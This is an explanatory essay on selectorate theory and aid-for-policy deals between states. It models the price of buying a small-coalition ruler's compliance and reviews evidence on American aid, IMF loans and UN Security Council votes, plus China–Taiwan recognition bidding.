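# Buying small-coalition rulers' compliance with international agreements through side payments

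## What it means to buy a ruler's agreement

Governments sometimes pay other governments to change their policies, using aid, loans, arms or trade privileges. The payment can buy a vote in an international body, a military base or a promise to give up a weapons programme. Selectorate theory, which describes how leaders stay in office, explains these deals by how they affect the leaders who make them. According to the theory, rulers who depend on a small number of supporters are the most likely to accept such payments.

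One example comes from the United Nations Security Council, whose fifteen member governments vote on sanctions and the use of force. Five are permanent members with a veto, and the General Assembly elects the other ten to two-year terms. In early 2003 the United States wanted the Council to approve an invasion of Iraq. Approval required nine votes and no veto, and Angola, then an elected member, was undecided. Angola's ambassador told the press that the country had long been asking for help to rebuild after years of war. Nobody was tying the request to Iraq, the ambassador added, "but it is all happening at the same time." An American official said that the Angolans had "a shopping list". The United States pledged aid, and the White House denied offering any quid pro quo.

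Lockwood (2013), in *International Vote Buying*, counts the episode among many in which one state offers another something of value for its vote. This is legal and fairly routine between states, although most countries' laws would treat it as bribery or election fraud in a domestic vote. But a seat may simply bring a poor country's needs to the world's attention, as Kuziemko and Werker (2006) point out in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, and a single case like Angola's cannot rule out this more innocent explanation.

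Still, both sides have reason to want the trade. Vreeland and Dreher, in *The Political Economy of the United Nations Security Council*, argue that the two governments value the same things differently. Aid is a small part of a rich country's budget, while a friendly vote helps its government justify a war at home and abroad. A poor country's government, worried about hunger and possible unrest, may have no firm view on a distant conflict and would rather have the money. But this does not explain who in the country gets the money, or whether those people also bear the burden of the changed policy. Answering those questions requires a theory of what rulers want.

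### Who keeps a ruler in office

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out a theory of leaders' political survival, which the same four political scientists developed at length in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office, because a leader who loses office can achieve nothing else in politics. After that, leaders want as much government money as possible to spend as they please.

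Two numbers describe any political system. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is the voters needed to win. Elsewhere the two can differ greatly in size. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives examples ranging from England in 1199, where 197 barons and the pope chose the next king, to Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where every adult had a vote but Saddam's hold on power depended on the Republican Guard and a clan of close kinsmen. A small-coalition ruler is a leader, like Saddam, whose winning coalition is a small part of the population.

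Most small-coalition rulers are autocrats, though coalition size is a less reliable guide to regime type for regimes between the extremes. Where local patrons deliver votes in blocs, as in many Indian constituencies or in Mexico under its long-ruling party, the PRI, a leader who appears to need millions of voters may need only the patrons.

Leaders hold their coalitions together with two kinds of reward. Public goods, such as security, clean water, the rule of law and schools, reach everyone in the country. Private goods, such as contracts, monopolies, posts, cash and immunity from prosecution, reach only members of the winning coalition. Most policies mix the two. Many African governments, for instance, made farmers sell to a state board at low prices and handed out cheap loans and fertiliser, which officials could steer to farmers who supported them.

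The size of the coalition determines which kind of reward gives a leader better value for money. Suppose two countries each have 20 million adults and a budget of $1 billion. Either leader could spend the whole budget on clinics and clean water worth $500 to every adult, or divide it among supporters.

| Winning coalition | Share of the budget per supporter | Value of the public good to each supporter | What supporters prefer |
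|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $500 | private goods |
| 10 million | $100 | $500 | public goods |

The clinics and water are worth $10 billion to the population, ten times what they cost, but the leader with 1,000 supporters has no reason to provide them. This does not depend on one leader being kinder than the other. Preferences switch from cash to public goods at a coalition of two million, where each supporter's share of the cash falls to $500. In practice, leaders provide some of both, and the mix shifts towards public goods as W grows.

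Supporters may stay with a ruler even when a rival offers more, because the rival can promise a large immediate reward but can't credibly promise future ones. In the Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita described the rival's opening bid as, in effect, an invitation to rob the palace. Once in power, however, the new leader learns which members of the selectorate are personally closest and builds a lasting coalition from them. Someone who changed sides has only a W/S chance of being included.

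Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write the condition for a supporter to stay loyal as follows:

v(g) + u(z) + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × u(z) ≥ v(ĝ) + u(ẑ)

The incumbent provides public goods g and gives each supporter private goods z; v and u measure how much a supporter values them. The same letters with hats describe the best offer a challenger can make by spending the entire budget at once. The discount factor δ is the weight a supporter gives to next year relative to this year. The long expression on the left is the value of a secure place in the coalition. It grows with 1 − W/S, the chance that a defector is left out of the new coalition.

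This example leaves public goods aside and assumes that supporters value next year's dollar at 90 cents. The ruler with 1,000 supporters holds rigged elections in which all 20 million adults vote. A challenger can promise each supporter a one-time payment of $1 million, but a defector then has only one chance in 20,000 of staying on the payroll. The incumbent can match that offer with a little over $100,000 a year, because a dependable stream of that size is worth $1 million today. Loyalty therefore costs about $100 million a year, and the ruler keeps the other $900 million. If the selectorate were instead 2,000 officers, as in a military junta, and the coalition stayed at 1,000, a defector would have an even chance of a place under the new leader, and the incumbent would have to pay each supporter about $182,000 a year. A ruler therefore spends less on loyalty when the coalition (W) is small,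 because there are fewer supporters to pay, and when the selectorate (S) is large, because defectors are more likely to lose their place.

This fits the observation, also in the 2008 article, that democratic leaders keep their jobs on average only about half as long as autocrats do. It is weak confirmation, since we would also expect autocrats to last longer if secret police kept them in power.

The theory's weak point is measurement. *Power Tool or Dull Blade* argues that the selectorate and the winning coalition are doubtful concepts in autocracies without working formal rules of succession, which are the systems of interest here. No published list identifies the supporters a dictator needs to stay in power. The basic model also gives every coalition member the same weight and reward, although one general with a tank division may matter more than a hundred officials. It seems safer to use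 the theory to predict the direction of an effect (smaller coalition, more private goods) than to calculate a specific payment.

### What counts as a side payment

A side payment is money, goods or favours that a state receives so that it will join or obey an agreement it would otherwise refuse or break. The government that pays, the buyer, gets a policy concession, which is a change of policy that the other government would not have made without the payment. When the payment is foreign aid, the exchange is an aid-for-policy deal, a term from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007).

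Selectorate theory implies that small-coalition rulers are well placed to make such deals. The whole population bears the loss from a policy concession, while the ruler can give the payment to the coalition as private goods. Aid also attracts such a ruler because, unlike tax revenue, it does not require the ruler to spend money keeping citizens healthy, informed and free enough to work productively. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith propose that their theory explains why many people in poor countries hate the United States and also want to live there. On this view, the concessions that American aid has bought harm these people, who can also see that American leaders, because they need large coalitions, provide public goods at home.

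A side payment buys a ruler's agreement only if the ruler would not have agreed without it. In November 1990, before the Gulf War, the Security Council voted to authorise force against Iraq. A month later, Paul interviewed Yemen's ambassador to the UN, 'Abdallah al-Ashtal, in *Eventually There Can Only Be an Arab Solution* (1991). Al-Ashtal spoke of "all kinds of pressures and inducements" and gave the example of Ethiopia, whose poor relations with Washington suddenly improved a great deal. But he also said that many countries had voted as they wished, and he had no motive to flatter the majority, since he had voted against the resolution. Rewarding a country that voted as it wished would not have changed its vote.

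The United States threatened Yemen itself. *Baker Twists Arms of Yemen, Colombia and Malaysia* (Baker 1995), an excerpt from the memoirs of the US secretary of state at the time, recounts his visit to President Saleh a week before the vote. Baker wanted the Yemenis to know that opposing the United States on the Council would have consequences for them, and $70 million a year in American aid was at risk. Saleh refused anyway, and the aid stopped. Refusing under threat leaves a ruler worse off than if the other government had never raised the subject, while turning down a side payment leaves the ruler no worse off. A side payment also costs the stronger government money when the ruler agrees, while a threat burdens it only when the ruler refuses and it has to act.

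In a long relationship, the line between inducement and threat blurs. In *Global Horse Trading*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008) describe a loan that the International Monetary Fund agreed with Zimbabwe in 1992, while Zimbabwe sat on the UN Security Council. They repeat a claim that the Fund threatened Zimbabwe with new conditions after it failed to support one resolution against Iraq. The only source for that claim is the journalist John Pilger, and Lockwood says Pilger's stories of this kind lack much corroboration. It is not in doubt, however, that the Fund pays such loans in instalments, which its board can stop. Once a ruler's supporters count on money that began as an inducement, the Fund can threaten to take it away.

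To the ruler, lifting a sanction resembles a side payment, since money or goods start to arrive in both cases. But the buyer is ending a harm that it imposed, so it needs a sanction already in place. Lifting the sanction may even profit the buyer's own exporters, whereas aid always comes out of somebody's budget.

Help with the cost of complying is also different from a side payment. If an agreement requires a country to dismantle a factory, a grant may pay for the engineers and inspectors. That is enough if the government was willing to comply but lacked the money. The grant does not compensate officials who lived off the factory's profits, however, and if they belong to the winning coalition, the ruler still has a reason to refuse. A side payment has to make up for their loss as well.

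A side payment goes to the state, so the definition excludes money that a diplomat personally receives in return for a country's vote. That is ordinary corruption, and Lockwood leaves it out of international vote buying for the same reason. In selectorate theory, the important question is how the ruler uses the side payment once the state has received it.

### Why a good agreement may still need payments

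Payments can serve better ends than buying a vote for a war. Some agreements would benefit nearly everyone and still fail without payment, because they supply a global public good. This is a benefit, such as a lower risk of nuclear war, that reaches people in every country whether or not their own government helped to provide it.

Suppose restraint by a country with 20 million adults would be worth $10 to each of the world's eight billion people but would cost that country $1 billion in lost income. The world would gain $80 billion. The country's own adults would gain $200 million, a fifth of what they would give up, so even a government that weighed all their interests equally would decline. A large winning coalition would not change that decision, because it does not include foreigners.

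The gap is wider with a small coalition. The 1,000 people whose support the ruler needs gain a total of $10,000 from the agreement. If the forbidden activity pays them a substantial amount, through a state company or a military budget, that gain is trivial by comparison. Appeals to the common good of humanity, or even to the good of the ruler's own country, are unlikely to sway such a ruler much. A payment might, because it can go to the people who would lose from the agreement, and the countries that stand to gain $80 billion can easily afford it.

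Whether buyers should try to purchase a ruler's agreement depends on the price and on how reliable the bargain is. The price is the amount that would leave the ruler at least as secure as before the concession, and the concession has to be worth that much to the buyers. A Security Council vote is easy to buy reliably because members vote in public and the vote is over in minutes. Restraint has to last for years, often where the buyer can't observe it. The ruler can take the money and secretly continue the banned activity, and the buyer can stop paying once the ruler has dismantled a factory.

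## How to work out the price

The price of an aid-for-policy deal has a lower and an upper limit. The ruler won't accept less than the minimum price, which is the smallest payment that leaves the ruler no less secure in office after the policy concession. The buyer's leader won't pay more than the concession is worth to that leader's hold on power. If the lower limit is above the upper one, there is no deal. Otherwise the two leaders can settle on any price between the limits, and the gap may be very wide.

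Bueno de Mesquita and Smith modelled this bargain in 2007 as one between two leaders, each trying to stay in office. Their 2009 paper, *A Political Economy of Aid*, concentrates on how coalition size and government revenue affect the bargain. Neither model depends on a leader caring about the country as a whole.

### What the ruler's supporters need

Before any deal, the ruler gives the coalition enough to beat the best offer that a challenger could make. The concession then makes life under this ruler worse for the supporters. It might offend their religion or their national pride, or expose a company they own to foreign competition. A challenger can promise to cancel it, so supporters may now be tempted by an offer that they would have turned down a month earlier. To be as safe as before, the ruler has to raise their rewards by enough to make up the loss, and the buyer's payment has to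 cover the rise. (The sums below assume that a challenger who cancelled the concession would lose the payment too.)

*The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) compares two versions of the selectorate model. If supporters know that the ruler will keep them on but can't be sure that a challenger would, the ruler can offer somewhat less than the challenger. If they are just as unsure of their place under the ruler, the ruler has to match the challenger's offer in full. The challenger takes power if even one member of the ruler's coalition defects. Taken literally, this means that a payment must compensate each supporter who loses from the concession, such as a general who loses a missile command, and not just the coalition on average.

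The argument also depends on a challenger being able to reverse the concession. Supporters can expect a new leader to withdraw troops from someone else's war or close a foreign base, but not to bring back a stockpile that the old leader destroyed. Once the stockpile is gone, they have less reason to switch. The danger to the ruler comes before the destruction, when removing the ruler would still prevent it.

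Two illustrations, both much simpler than Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's own models, help to put numbers on the lower limit. In the first, each supporter loses v dollars from the concession, and v dollars in cash makes up for it exactly:

minimum price = W × v

If v is $5,000, a ruler with 1,000 supporters needs $5 million, while one with 10 million supporters needs $50 billion for the same concession. Sherman (2012) reports essentially this argument in *Bad Behavior, Good Politics, and Ideas*, taking it from *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's popular account of their theory. Even when a concession costs each supporter a lot, a small coalition has fewer people to pay off.

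The $50 billion is too high, though, because a leader with 10 million supporters would compensate them with public goods instead of cash. In the previous section's example, $1 billion of clinics and clean water was worth $500 to every adult, so at that rate $10 billion would make up a loss of $5,000 each. The minimum price therefore rises with the coalition until W reaches two million, where cash and public goods cost the same, and then stays at $10 billion. That is still 2,000 times what the ruler with 1,000 supporters needs. The real price is probably higher, since the twentieth clinic in a district does less good than the first.

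Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2009 model depends on the same difference. They argue that leaders who rely on public goods find it hard to compensate supporters for a concession, while a small-coalition ruler can simply add the buyer's money to what supporters already get.

### What the buyer's leader will pay

For the buyer's citizens, the concession works like a public good. If a foreign government opens its ports to the buyer's navy, all of them get any extra security that results. But the buyer's leader pays for the concession with money that can no longer be spent on supporters at home.

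Suppose the concession is worth $20 to each of the buyer's 100 million coalition members. Together they value it at $2 billion, so they would rather have the concession than share out any smaller sum. A leader with only 1,000 coalition members, each also valuing the concession at $20, would pay at most $20,000. This is why the theory predicts that the buyers in most aid-for-policy deals will be large-coalition governments.

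The upper limit is lower if other public spending could please the same people for less. If each dollar spent on roads and hospitals at home gave the same 100 million people benefits worth $4 in total, spending $500 million that way would please them as much as the concession, so the leader should pay no more than $500 million for it. For simplicity, the table keeps the limit at $2 billion. It shows rulers whose winning coalitions differ in size, with each supporter losing $5,000.

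| Ruler's winning coalition | Minimum price | Can the buyer afford it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5 million | yes, easily |
| 100,000 | $500 million | yes |
| 400,000 | $2 billion | only just |
| 1 million | $5 billion | no |

The table helps explain why two predictions of the 2007 and 2009 models are compatible. Small-coalition rulers are more likely to get aid, but among the governments that do get it, those with larger coalitions get more. The ruler's minimum price rises with W, so a buyer who still wants the concession has to pay more. In the table, the buyer pays nothing past 400,000 supporters. In the modelers' own tests, records of Western aid from 1960 to 2001 fit both predictions.

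A payment may be small just because the ruler was cheap to buy, so its size doesn't show that the buyer was reluctant or the concession unimportant. Nor does a large payment show that a government is easy to buy, since it may be close to the most the buyer would have paid.

### When another dollar means less to the rich

The first illustration treats $5,000 as the same loss for everyone, which is hard to believe. A government with annual revenue of $1 billion could give 1,000 supporters $1 million each, or 10 million supporters $100 each. A $5,000 loss is 0.5% of what each supporter in the smaller group could get in a year, but fifty times what each could get in the larger group.

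Economists often deal with this by assuming logarithmic utility, which means that the same percentage rise in income adds the same amount to anyone's wellbeing, whether they are rich or poor. The second illustration uses this assumption. The ruler spends the entire revenue, R, on private goods, so each supporter receives R/W. The concession lowers each supporter's wellbeing by v, which is now a loss of utility and not a sum of money. A payment A makes up for the loss when

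ln((R + A)/W) − v = ln(R/W)

A logarithm turns division into subtraction, so each side contains −ln W, and the two cancel. What remains is ln(R + A) = ln(R) + v, which gives

A = R(e^v − 1)

If v is 0.05, every supporter needs a rise of about 5.1 per cent. On revenue of $1 billion, this comes to about $51 million. The total is the same whether there are 1,000 supporters, who get roughly $51,000 each, or 10 million, who get roughly $5 each.

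Coalition size drops out of the formula because each member's pay is inversely proportional to the number of members. Having few supporters therefore does not by itself make a ruler cheap to buy, though coalition size can still affect the price in other ways. The first formula makes small coalitions look cheaper because it assumes that a millionaire and a farmer lose the same number of dollars. Small coalitions are cheaper to compensate if the value of extra money falls more slowly than the logarithm implies, and more expensive if it falls faster, because people who already have so much barely notice another payment.

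One way the size of the selectorate affects the price is through the loyalty of the ruler's supporters. The formula uses all of the ruler's revenue, so it fits a ruler who must match a challenger's entire budget. But with a selectorate of 20 million, the ruler in the previous section kept 1,000 supporters loyal for about $100 million a year, and giving them a 5.1 per cent rise costs only about $5 million. When the selectorate was a junta of 2,000 officers, loyalty cost about $182 million, and the same rise costs a little over $9 million. This matches another result of the 2007 model, that aid falls as the recipient's selectorate grows. It also means that coalition size matters again, because members of a coalition that makes up a larger share of the selectorate are less afraid of being left out and cost more to keep loyal.

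The price also depends on v itself, which may differ between the elite and everyone else. If a concession raises the price of bread, supporters with foreign bank accounts will hardly feel it. They are cheap to compensate, and the burden falls on people the ruler can ignore. But if the concession closes a weapons programme that employs the ruler's generals and enriches their contractors, most of the loss falls inside the coalition, so even a small coalition may be expensive to compensate. I think who bears the loss matters more than the number of supporters, and a buyer should probably start by asking which supporters would lose, and how much.

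The formula explains why the sum rises with wealth. At the same v of 0.05, a ruler with revenue of $10 billion needs about $513 million, ten times as much as a ruler with $1 billion. Supporters of a rich government already have plenty, so it takes more money to make up the same loss. Poor rulers are therefore more likely to sell their compliance, and rich ones get more when they do. By this formula, large, rich autocracies such as China are expensive to pay, even if their leaders depend on very few people.

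Salience, meaning how much the policy matters to the governments that bargain over it, can raise both the ruler's minimum price and the most the buyer will pay. If a concession hurts supporters ten times as much (v = 0.5), the minimum price on revenue of $1 billion is about $649 million, more than twelve times the original price. A deal can still be possible at a higher price if the policy also matters more to the buyer's public, because the buyer's upper limit rises too. If it matters more only to the ruler's supporters, the minimum price may exceed that limit, making a deal impossible.

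### Who gains and who loses

The two leaders make a deal only if both gain. The buyer's leader gets a policy that voters like, and the ruler gets money to keep supporters loyal. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that the buyer's citizens are no worse off, but the recipient's citizens lose.

The country's loss can be far larger than the payment. Suppose a ruler accepts $10 million for a concession that costs 1,000 supporters $5,000 each and the country's 20 million adults an average of $50 each. After compensating the supporters, the ruler keeps $5 million. The adults lose $1 billion, a hundred times what the buyer paid. Even if the concession were worth only $100 million to the buyer's citizens, both leaders would still want the deal, because neither has a reason to count the other $900 million.

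This result depends on the citizens disliking the concession. If a ruler takes money to shut a factory that poisons a river, the people downstream gain from the cleaner water even if they receive none of the money. They may still be harmed by the deal, because the money helps the ruler stay in power. A buyer that cares about them has to weigh the cleaner river against more years of the same government.

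### Where the price settles

In the example with 1,000 supporters, any price between $5 million and $2 billion would suit both leaders. The price they settle on depends on how they bargain. It will be little more than $5 million if the buyer can make a credible final offer, and nearly $2 billion if the ruler can.

In *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy*, Malis and Smith (2021) study a related trade, in which a leader makes concessions in return for a visit from a powerful foreign counterpart. The visit publicly signals support and can help the host survive in office. Malis and Smith work out how much the host must concede under different bargaining rules, because the two leaders' preferences alone don't determine the amount.

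The buyer also has to guess the minimum price. Only the ruler knows how angry the generals are, and the ruler has good reason to exaggerate. A government that already favours the buyer's policy can act reluctant and collect money for something it would have done anyway. A buyer who has heard too many exaggerated claims may instead offer too little to a ruler who is telling the truth, and lose a deal that both could have accepted.

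### When there is more than one buyer

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith returned to these deals in a 2016 article, *Competition and Collaboration in Aid-for-Policy Deals*. Depending on what it wants, a second buyer can compete and raise the price, or collaborate and help to pay it.

Competition from another buyer is the first thing that can raise the price. In the earlier example, a ruler with 1,000 supporters would make the concession for $5 million. If a rival government offers the ruler $300 million to refuse, agreeing means giving up that money, so the first buyer has to pay at least $305 million. Only $5 million of this depends on the coalition. The rest depends on how much the rival will spend, so a ruler who looked very cheap can become expensive without any change at home. If the rival would offer more than $1.995 billion, the price would exceed $2 billion and the first buyer would drop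 out.

*Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler 2025) models this kind of rivalry and applies the model to the Cold War. Each country chooses a position between the United States and the Soviet Union, and both powers can offer it payments and threaten its trade. Payments are highest where the two powers are about equally strong. Where one dominates, the weaker power would have to spend too much to win the country over, so the two don't really bid against each other. The Cold War record fits this pattern. Many non-aligned countries took money from both sides, but neither side gave much to Latin America, where the United States dominated economically.

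Meyer and Wesseler also use the model to estimate what happens when one bidder leaves, taking the shutdown of USAID, the American government's aid agency, as their example. In their simulation, China reduces its aid to most countries, because without competition it can buy their alignment for less. It spends more in some countries, including some in Eastern Europe and Latin America, that it now has a chance of drawing away from the United States. The average recipient moves only modestly towards China. These projections rely on effects estimated from Cold War data, and China may not behave as the Soviet Union did.

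Buyers who want the same concession can pool their money, but each would prefer the others to pay. Two governments that would each pay up to $2 billion can together afford a ruler who needs $4 billion. At $5,000 per supporter, pooling doubles the largest coalition they can compensate, from 400,000 people to 800,000. But if the ruler needs only $5 million, each government may wait for the other to pay, and a deal that either could easily afford may not happen.

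Some evidence suggests that donors do both. *Competition and Buck-passing in the Political Economy of Aid* reports that donors compete where their foreign policy interests are strongest and the recipient's need is greatest, but leave the job to others where need is just as great and their interests are minimal. *A Strategic Political Economy of Aid* uses a model with two donors and two recipients to explain why donors may commit too much in some places and too little in others. If an agreement supplies a global public good, donors seem more likely to commit too little, since every country benefits whether or not it helped to pay.

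### Bidding for the recognition of China or Taiwan

Diplomatic recognition is an unusually clear case of buyers with opposite goals. The government in Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and opposes formal relations between Taiwan and other states. In practice, a country has to choose between an embassy in Beijing and one in Taipei, and both governments have used aid to influence the choice.

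For a small, distant country, the ruler's supporters may lose almost nothing from the choice. If v is close to zero, the formulas give a minimum price close to zero, and a single buyer could get recognition for very little. The ruler can ask for a substantial sum because there is another bidder. The price is then much easier to estimate from the two governments' budgets and determination than from the size of the winning coalition.

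*Contesting Influence* (Caiazzo, Panizza and Zazzaro, 2026) traces aid to countries before and after they switched diplomatic recognition between Taiwan and China. Fifteen countries in its data switched between 2000 and 2019. Fourteen dropped Taiwan, and St Lucia moved the other way. For the fourteen, Chinese aid tended to rise in the years before the switch and then level off, while American aid stayed flat. This pattern would fit Beijing paying in advance to win a country over and then paying to keep it. It would also fit a slower process in which growing business with China brought both the aid and the switch. The figures cover all of China's development aid to these countries, so they can't be read as the price of recognition.

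Recognition of Beijing or Taipei is reversible, so in principle a ruler can sell it to one government and a few years later to the other. Countries do sometimes switch back, as Nauru did when it recognised Beijing in 2002 and returned to Taipei in 2005.

The study's main question is whether the United States gives more aid where China does. Simple comparisons are unreliable because a war or hurricane can bring in aid from both. When Caiazzo and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year, the link between Chinese and American aid was small and statistically insignificant.

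They then looked for changes in Chinese aid with causes inside China. When Chinese factories produce too much steel, cement, glass, iron and aluminium, Beijing has a reason to finance building projects abroad that use up the surplus. More of that money goes to countries that do not recognise Taiwan. Using only the changes in Chinese aid that this pattern predicts, they estimated that a 1 per cent increase in Chinese aid to a country raises American aid by about 0.3 per cent. The response was stronger in countries that are important markets for American exports. After Xi Jinping became China's leader in 2012, it was also stronger in years when the two powers disagreed more at the United Nations.

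This is decent evidence of rivalry, but the estimate depends heavily on countries where recognition of Taiwan was in dispute, and Caiazzo and colleagues say that it should not be taken as an average for all recipients. They also accept that the two powers may sometimes be responding to the same needs. The study measures money committed, not what the United States got for it, so an increase in American aid does not show that any particular concession became more expensive.

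A buyer can also respond to competition by asking for less. Caiazzo and colleagues cite Hernandez, who found that the World Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to its loans in African countries that also received Chinese funding. They also cite Watkins, who found that Chinese assistance made governments in sub-Saharan Africa less likely to comply with World Bank project conditions. A ruler with a second source of money can hold out for a larger payment, or take the same payment and do less in return.

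## What records of aid and United Nations votes show

The models of aid-for-policy deals predict which governments will receive aid and how much. Rich countries have published their aid figures for decades, so researchers can check those predictions fairly easily. It is harder to find out what the money bought, because neither side has much reason to write it down. Most researchers have turned to votes at the United Nations, where governments take public positions on matters the United States often cares about.

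### Who gets aid, and how much

Records of aid from members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, fit Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's two predictions about coalition size. In these records, poorer countries were more likely to receive aid, but among recipients, the amount rose with the recipient's wealth and the salience of its policies.

The larger sums for richer recipients are the hardest result to explain as charity. A donor that cared about need would give the most to the poorest recipients, whereas a donor buying compliance has to pay a richer ruler more. The larger sums for larger coalitions are weaker evidence, since a donor that simply liked democracies would give in the same way. But such a donor would be unlikely to favour small-coalition governments when choosing whom to aid, so the two coalition results together support the theory better than either does alone.

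The United States gives aid to almost every poor country. In Kuziemko and Werker's records for developing countries from 1946 to 2001, over three-quarters of country-years (one country in one year) included American economic aid, and nearly half included military aid. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) reports American aid in 80 per cent of eligible country-years from 1960 to 2015. The exceptions, such as Cuba, usually have political causes. Receiving American aid is therefore no sign that a government has sold anything. A large and sudden change in the amount would be more informative, especially if it came just when the government acquired something to sell.

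### What a Security Council seat is worth

Election to the Security Council gives a government a vote it can sell for two years, after which the rules bar immediate re-election. Countries campaign for their seats years ahead, without knowing which crises will reach the Council during their term. Cameroon and Angola could not have foreseen that they would be members when the United States wanted approval to invade Iraq. This makes membership something like a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control raise the value of some governments' votes and not others'.

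Kuziemko and Werker compared the American aid each country received while on the Council with what it received in other years, allowing for regional and worldwide trends. They found an average increase of 59 per cent. Given the standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to about 150 per cent, so the timing of the increase is more persuasive evidence than its average size.

| Year | American aid compared with the country's usual level |
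|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% |
| Year of election | +52% |
| First year on the Council | +55% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% |
| First year after leaving | +22% |
| Second year after leaving | +16% |

Only the rises in the election year and the second year of service are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the evidence for the second-year rise is much stronger. Still, the pattern counts against the innocent explanation that a seat draws attention to a poor country's needs. Those needs would remain after the term ended, and donors who had learned of them would presumably keep giving.

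Kuziemko and Werker also sorted years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. In the quietest third of years, members got essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest third, their aid rose by nearly 170 per cent. That estimate falls to about 110 per cent when the comparison also allows for national income, a step that drops many countries because they lack income data. A government cannot choose to serve in a year of crisis, so the kind of country that wins a seat cannot easily explain this difference.

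Money also came through the UN's own agencies. UN aid rose by only 8 per cent on average, which could easily be chance, but by about 53 per cent in the busiest years. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, seems to account for most of the effect, and the United States has long had great influence there.

*Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, a 2009 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, cites the rise in American aid as 56 per cent instead of 59, but supports the finding. It adds that existing recipients got only modestly more, and that much of the increase came from countries that started to receive American aid once they were on the council. American aid almost never ended during a country's term, so Yemen's punishment for its vote on Iraq was unusual.

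These averages cover both democracies and autocracies. They are good evidence that the United States pays for something when a country joins the Council, but they do not show that small-coalition rulers are the most willing to sell it.

### Whether the money changed votes

Early studies of the Council recorded membership but not votes. Dreher and colleagues collected 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015, including proposals that failed. For each year, they separated the elected members that always voted with the United States from those that disagreed at least once. American aid rose by about 42 per cent for the loyal members and hardly at all for the others. Loans from the International Monetary Fund followed the same pattern, rising by 51 per cent for loyal members. World Bank loans to loyal members rose by about as much, but the difference between loyal and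 other members could be due to chance.

Friendly governments might vote with the United States and also receive its aid without exchanging one for the other. To allow for this, Dreher and colleagues took into account how closely each country had voted with the United States the year before in the General Assembly, where all UN members have a vote. After this adjustment, American aid to loyal members still rose by about 33 per cent, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. They accept that something else may still influence both votes and aid.

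The form of payment seems to depend on how friendly the recipient government is to the United States. American politicians can attack a president for sending aid to an unfriendly government, but they have more trouble tracing American influence over an IMF loan. Dreher and colleagues found that the United States rewarded allies with its own aid and less friendly governments through the IMF and the World Bank. When Tanzania, which they class as friendly, joined the UN Security Council in 1975, its American aid rose from $38 million to $116 million. American aid to Bangladesh, a less friendly member, fell in 1979, while its IMF loan commitments rose from nothing to $85 million that year and $400 million the next.

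In 1979, Bangladesh voted for a Security Council resolution calling on Iran to release American hostages. It might well have done so without payment. Many Council resolutions pass unanimously, and in about half of the yearly voting records, the member never opposed the United States. A payment to a loyal member may have changed its vote, rewarded a vote it had already decided on, or kept it friendly in case a harder decision came up.

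In a footnote to their working paper, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith checked whether Council members began to vote more like the United States in the General Assembly. The shift was slight and statistically insignificant. Members' military alliances moved a little closer to America's in a simple comparison, but this difference lost its significance in a comparison with similar countries off the Council.

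If the extra money had bought a general change of foreign policy, some of that change should have shown up in those Assembly votes. The money may have bought only votes in the Security Council, since a president who needs nine votes on Iraq has no reason to pay for support in the Assembly. Or the United States may often have paid for votes that it would have got anyway. Nobody can observe how a member that was paid would have voted without the money, so the records do not settle which explanation is right. The evidence that a Council seat attracts money is much stronger than the evidence that the money changed policy.

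### What happened in the members' countries

The theory also predicts that such deals harm the recipient's citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared countries elected to the Council with countries that were not, over the four years after an election. Income per head grew by a total of 5.2 per cent in the members and 8.7 per cent in the other countries, a gap of a little under one percentage point a year. Members also became slightly less democratic, while the other countries became slightly more so. Press restrictions increased by about three points more in the members, on a 100-point scale.

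Bueno de Mesquita and Smith then matched each member with the four non-members most like it in population, income and level of democracy. They found the harm only in non-democracies.

| Four-year change, compared with similar non-members | Democracies | Non-democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per head | +0.7 points | −5.0 points |
| Democracy score, from 0 to 1 | +0.02 | −0.06 |
| Press restrictions, from 0 to 100 | −0.2 | +5.8 |

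All three differences for democracies could easily be due to chance, but each of those for non-democracies is unlikely to be. However, the estimated size of the growth effect depends on the method. For a complete autocracy, it is about 4 points compared with the same country in other periods, and about 7 points compared with other countries in the same region and year. Only the larger estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero.

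Selectorate theory would attribute the split to aid making small-coalition rulers less dependent on taxes, while democratic leaders still have to spend extra money on things voters want. This explanation does not require the ruler's UN votes to have changed. A vote on a war elsewhere seldom slows growth at home, so if membership did the damage, the money that came with it is the more likely cause.

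### Whether aid did the damage

Bashir and Lim (2013), in *Misplaced Blame*, reasoned that if aid caused the harm, Council members whose aid did not rise should have escaped it. They looked at those members separately and found that membership was still associated with poor outcomes, again disproportionately in non-democracies. This is a serious problem for the argument that aid caused the harm.

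They suggest two other explanations. A government on the Council may fear international punishment less and feel freer to repress its people or mismanage its economy. Or the countries that win seats may already differ from the rest in some way researchers have missed.

In *Aid*, a reply in the same journal issue, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013) argued that foreign aid is only one kind of easy money and that loans can serve the same purpose. Their tests showed that lenders used loans instead of aid to bribe Council members. Later evidence about IMF and World Bank lending to less friendly members makes this more plausible. A member that received no extra American aid may still have been paid through loans. But the reply weakens the original test, which used membership to stand in for aid. Its argument would be stronger if members that received neither aid nor loans had done no worse than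 other countries.

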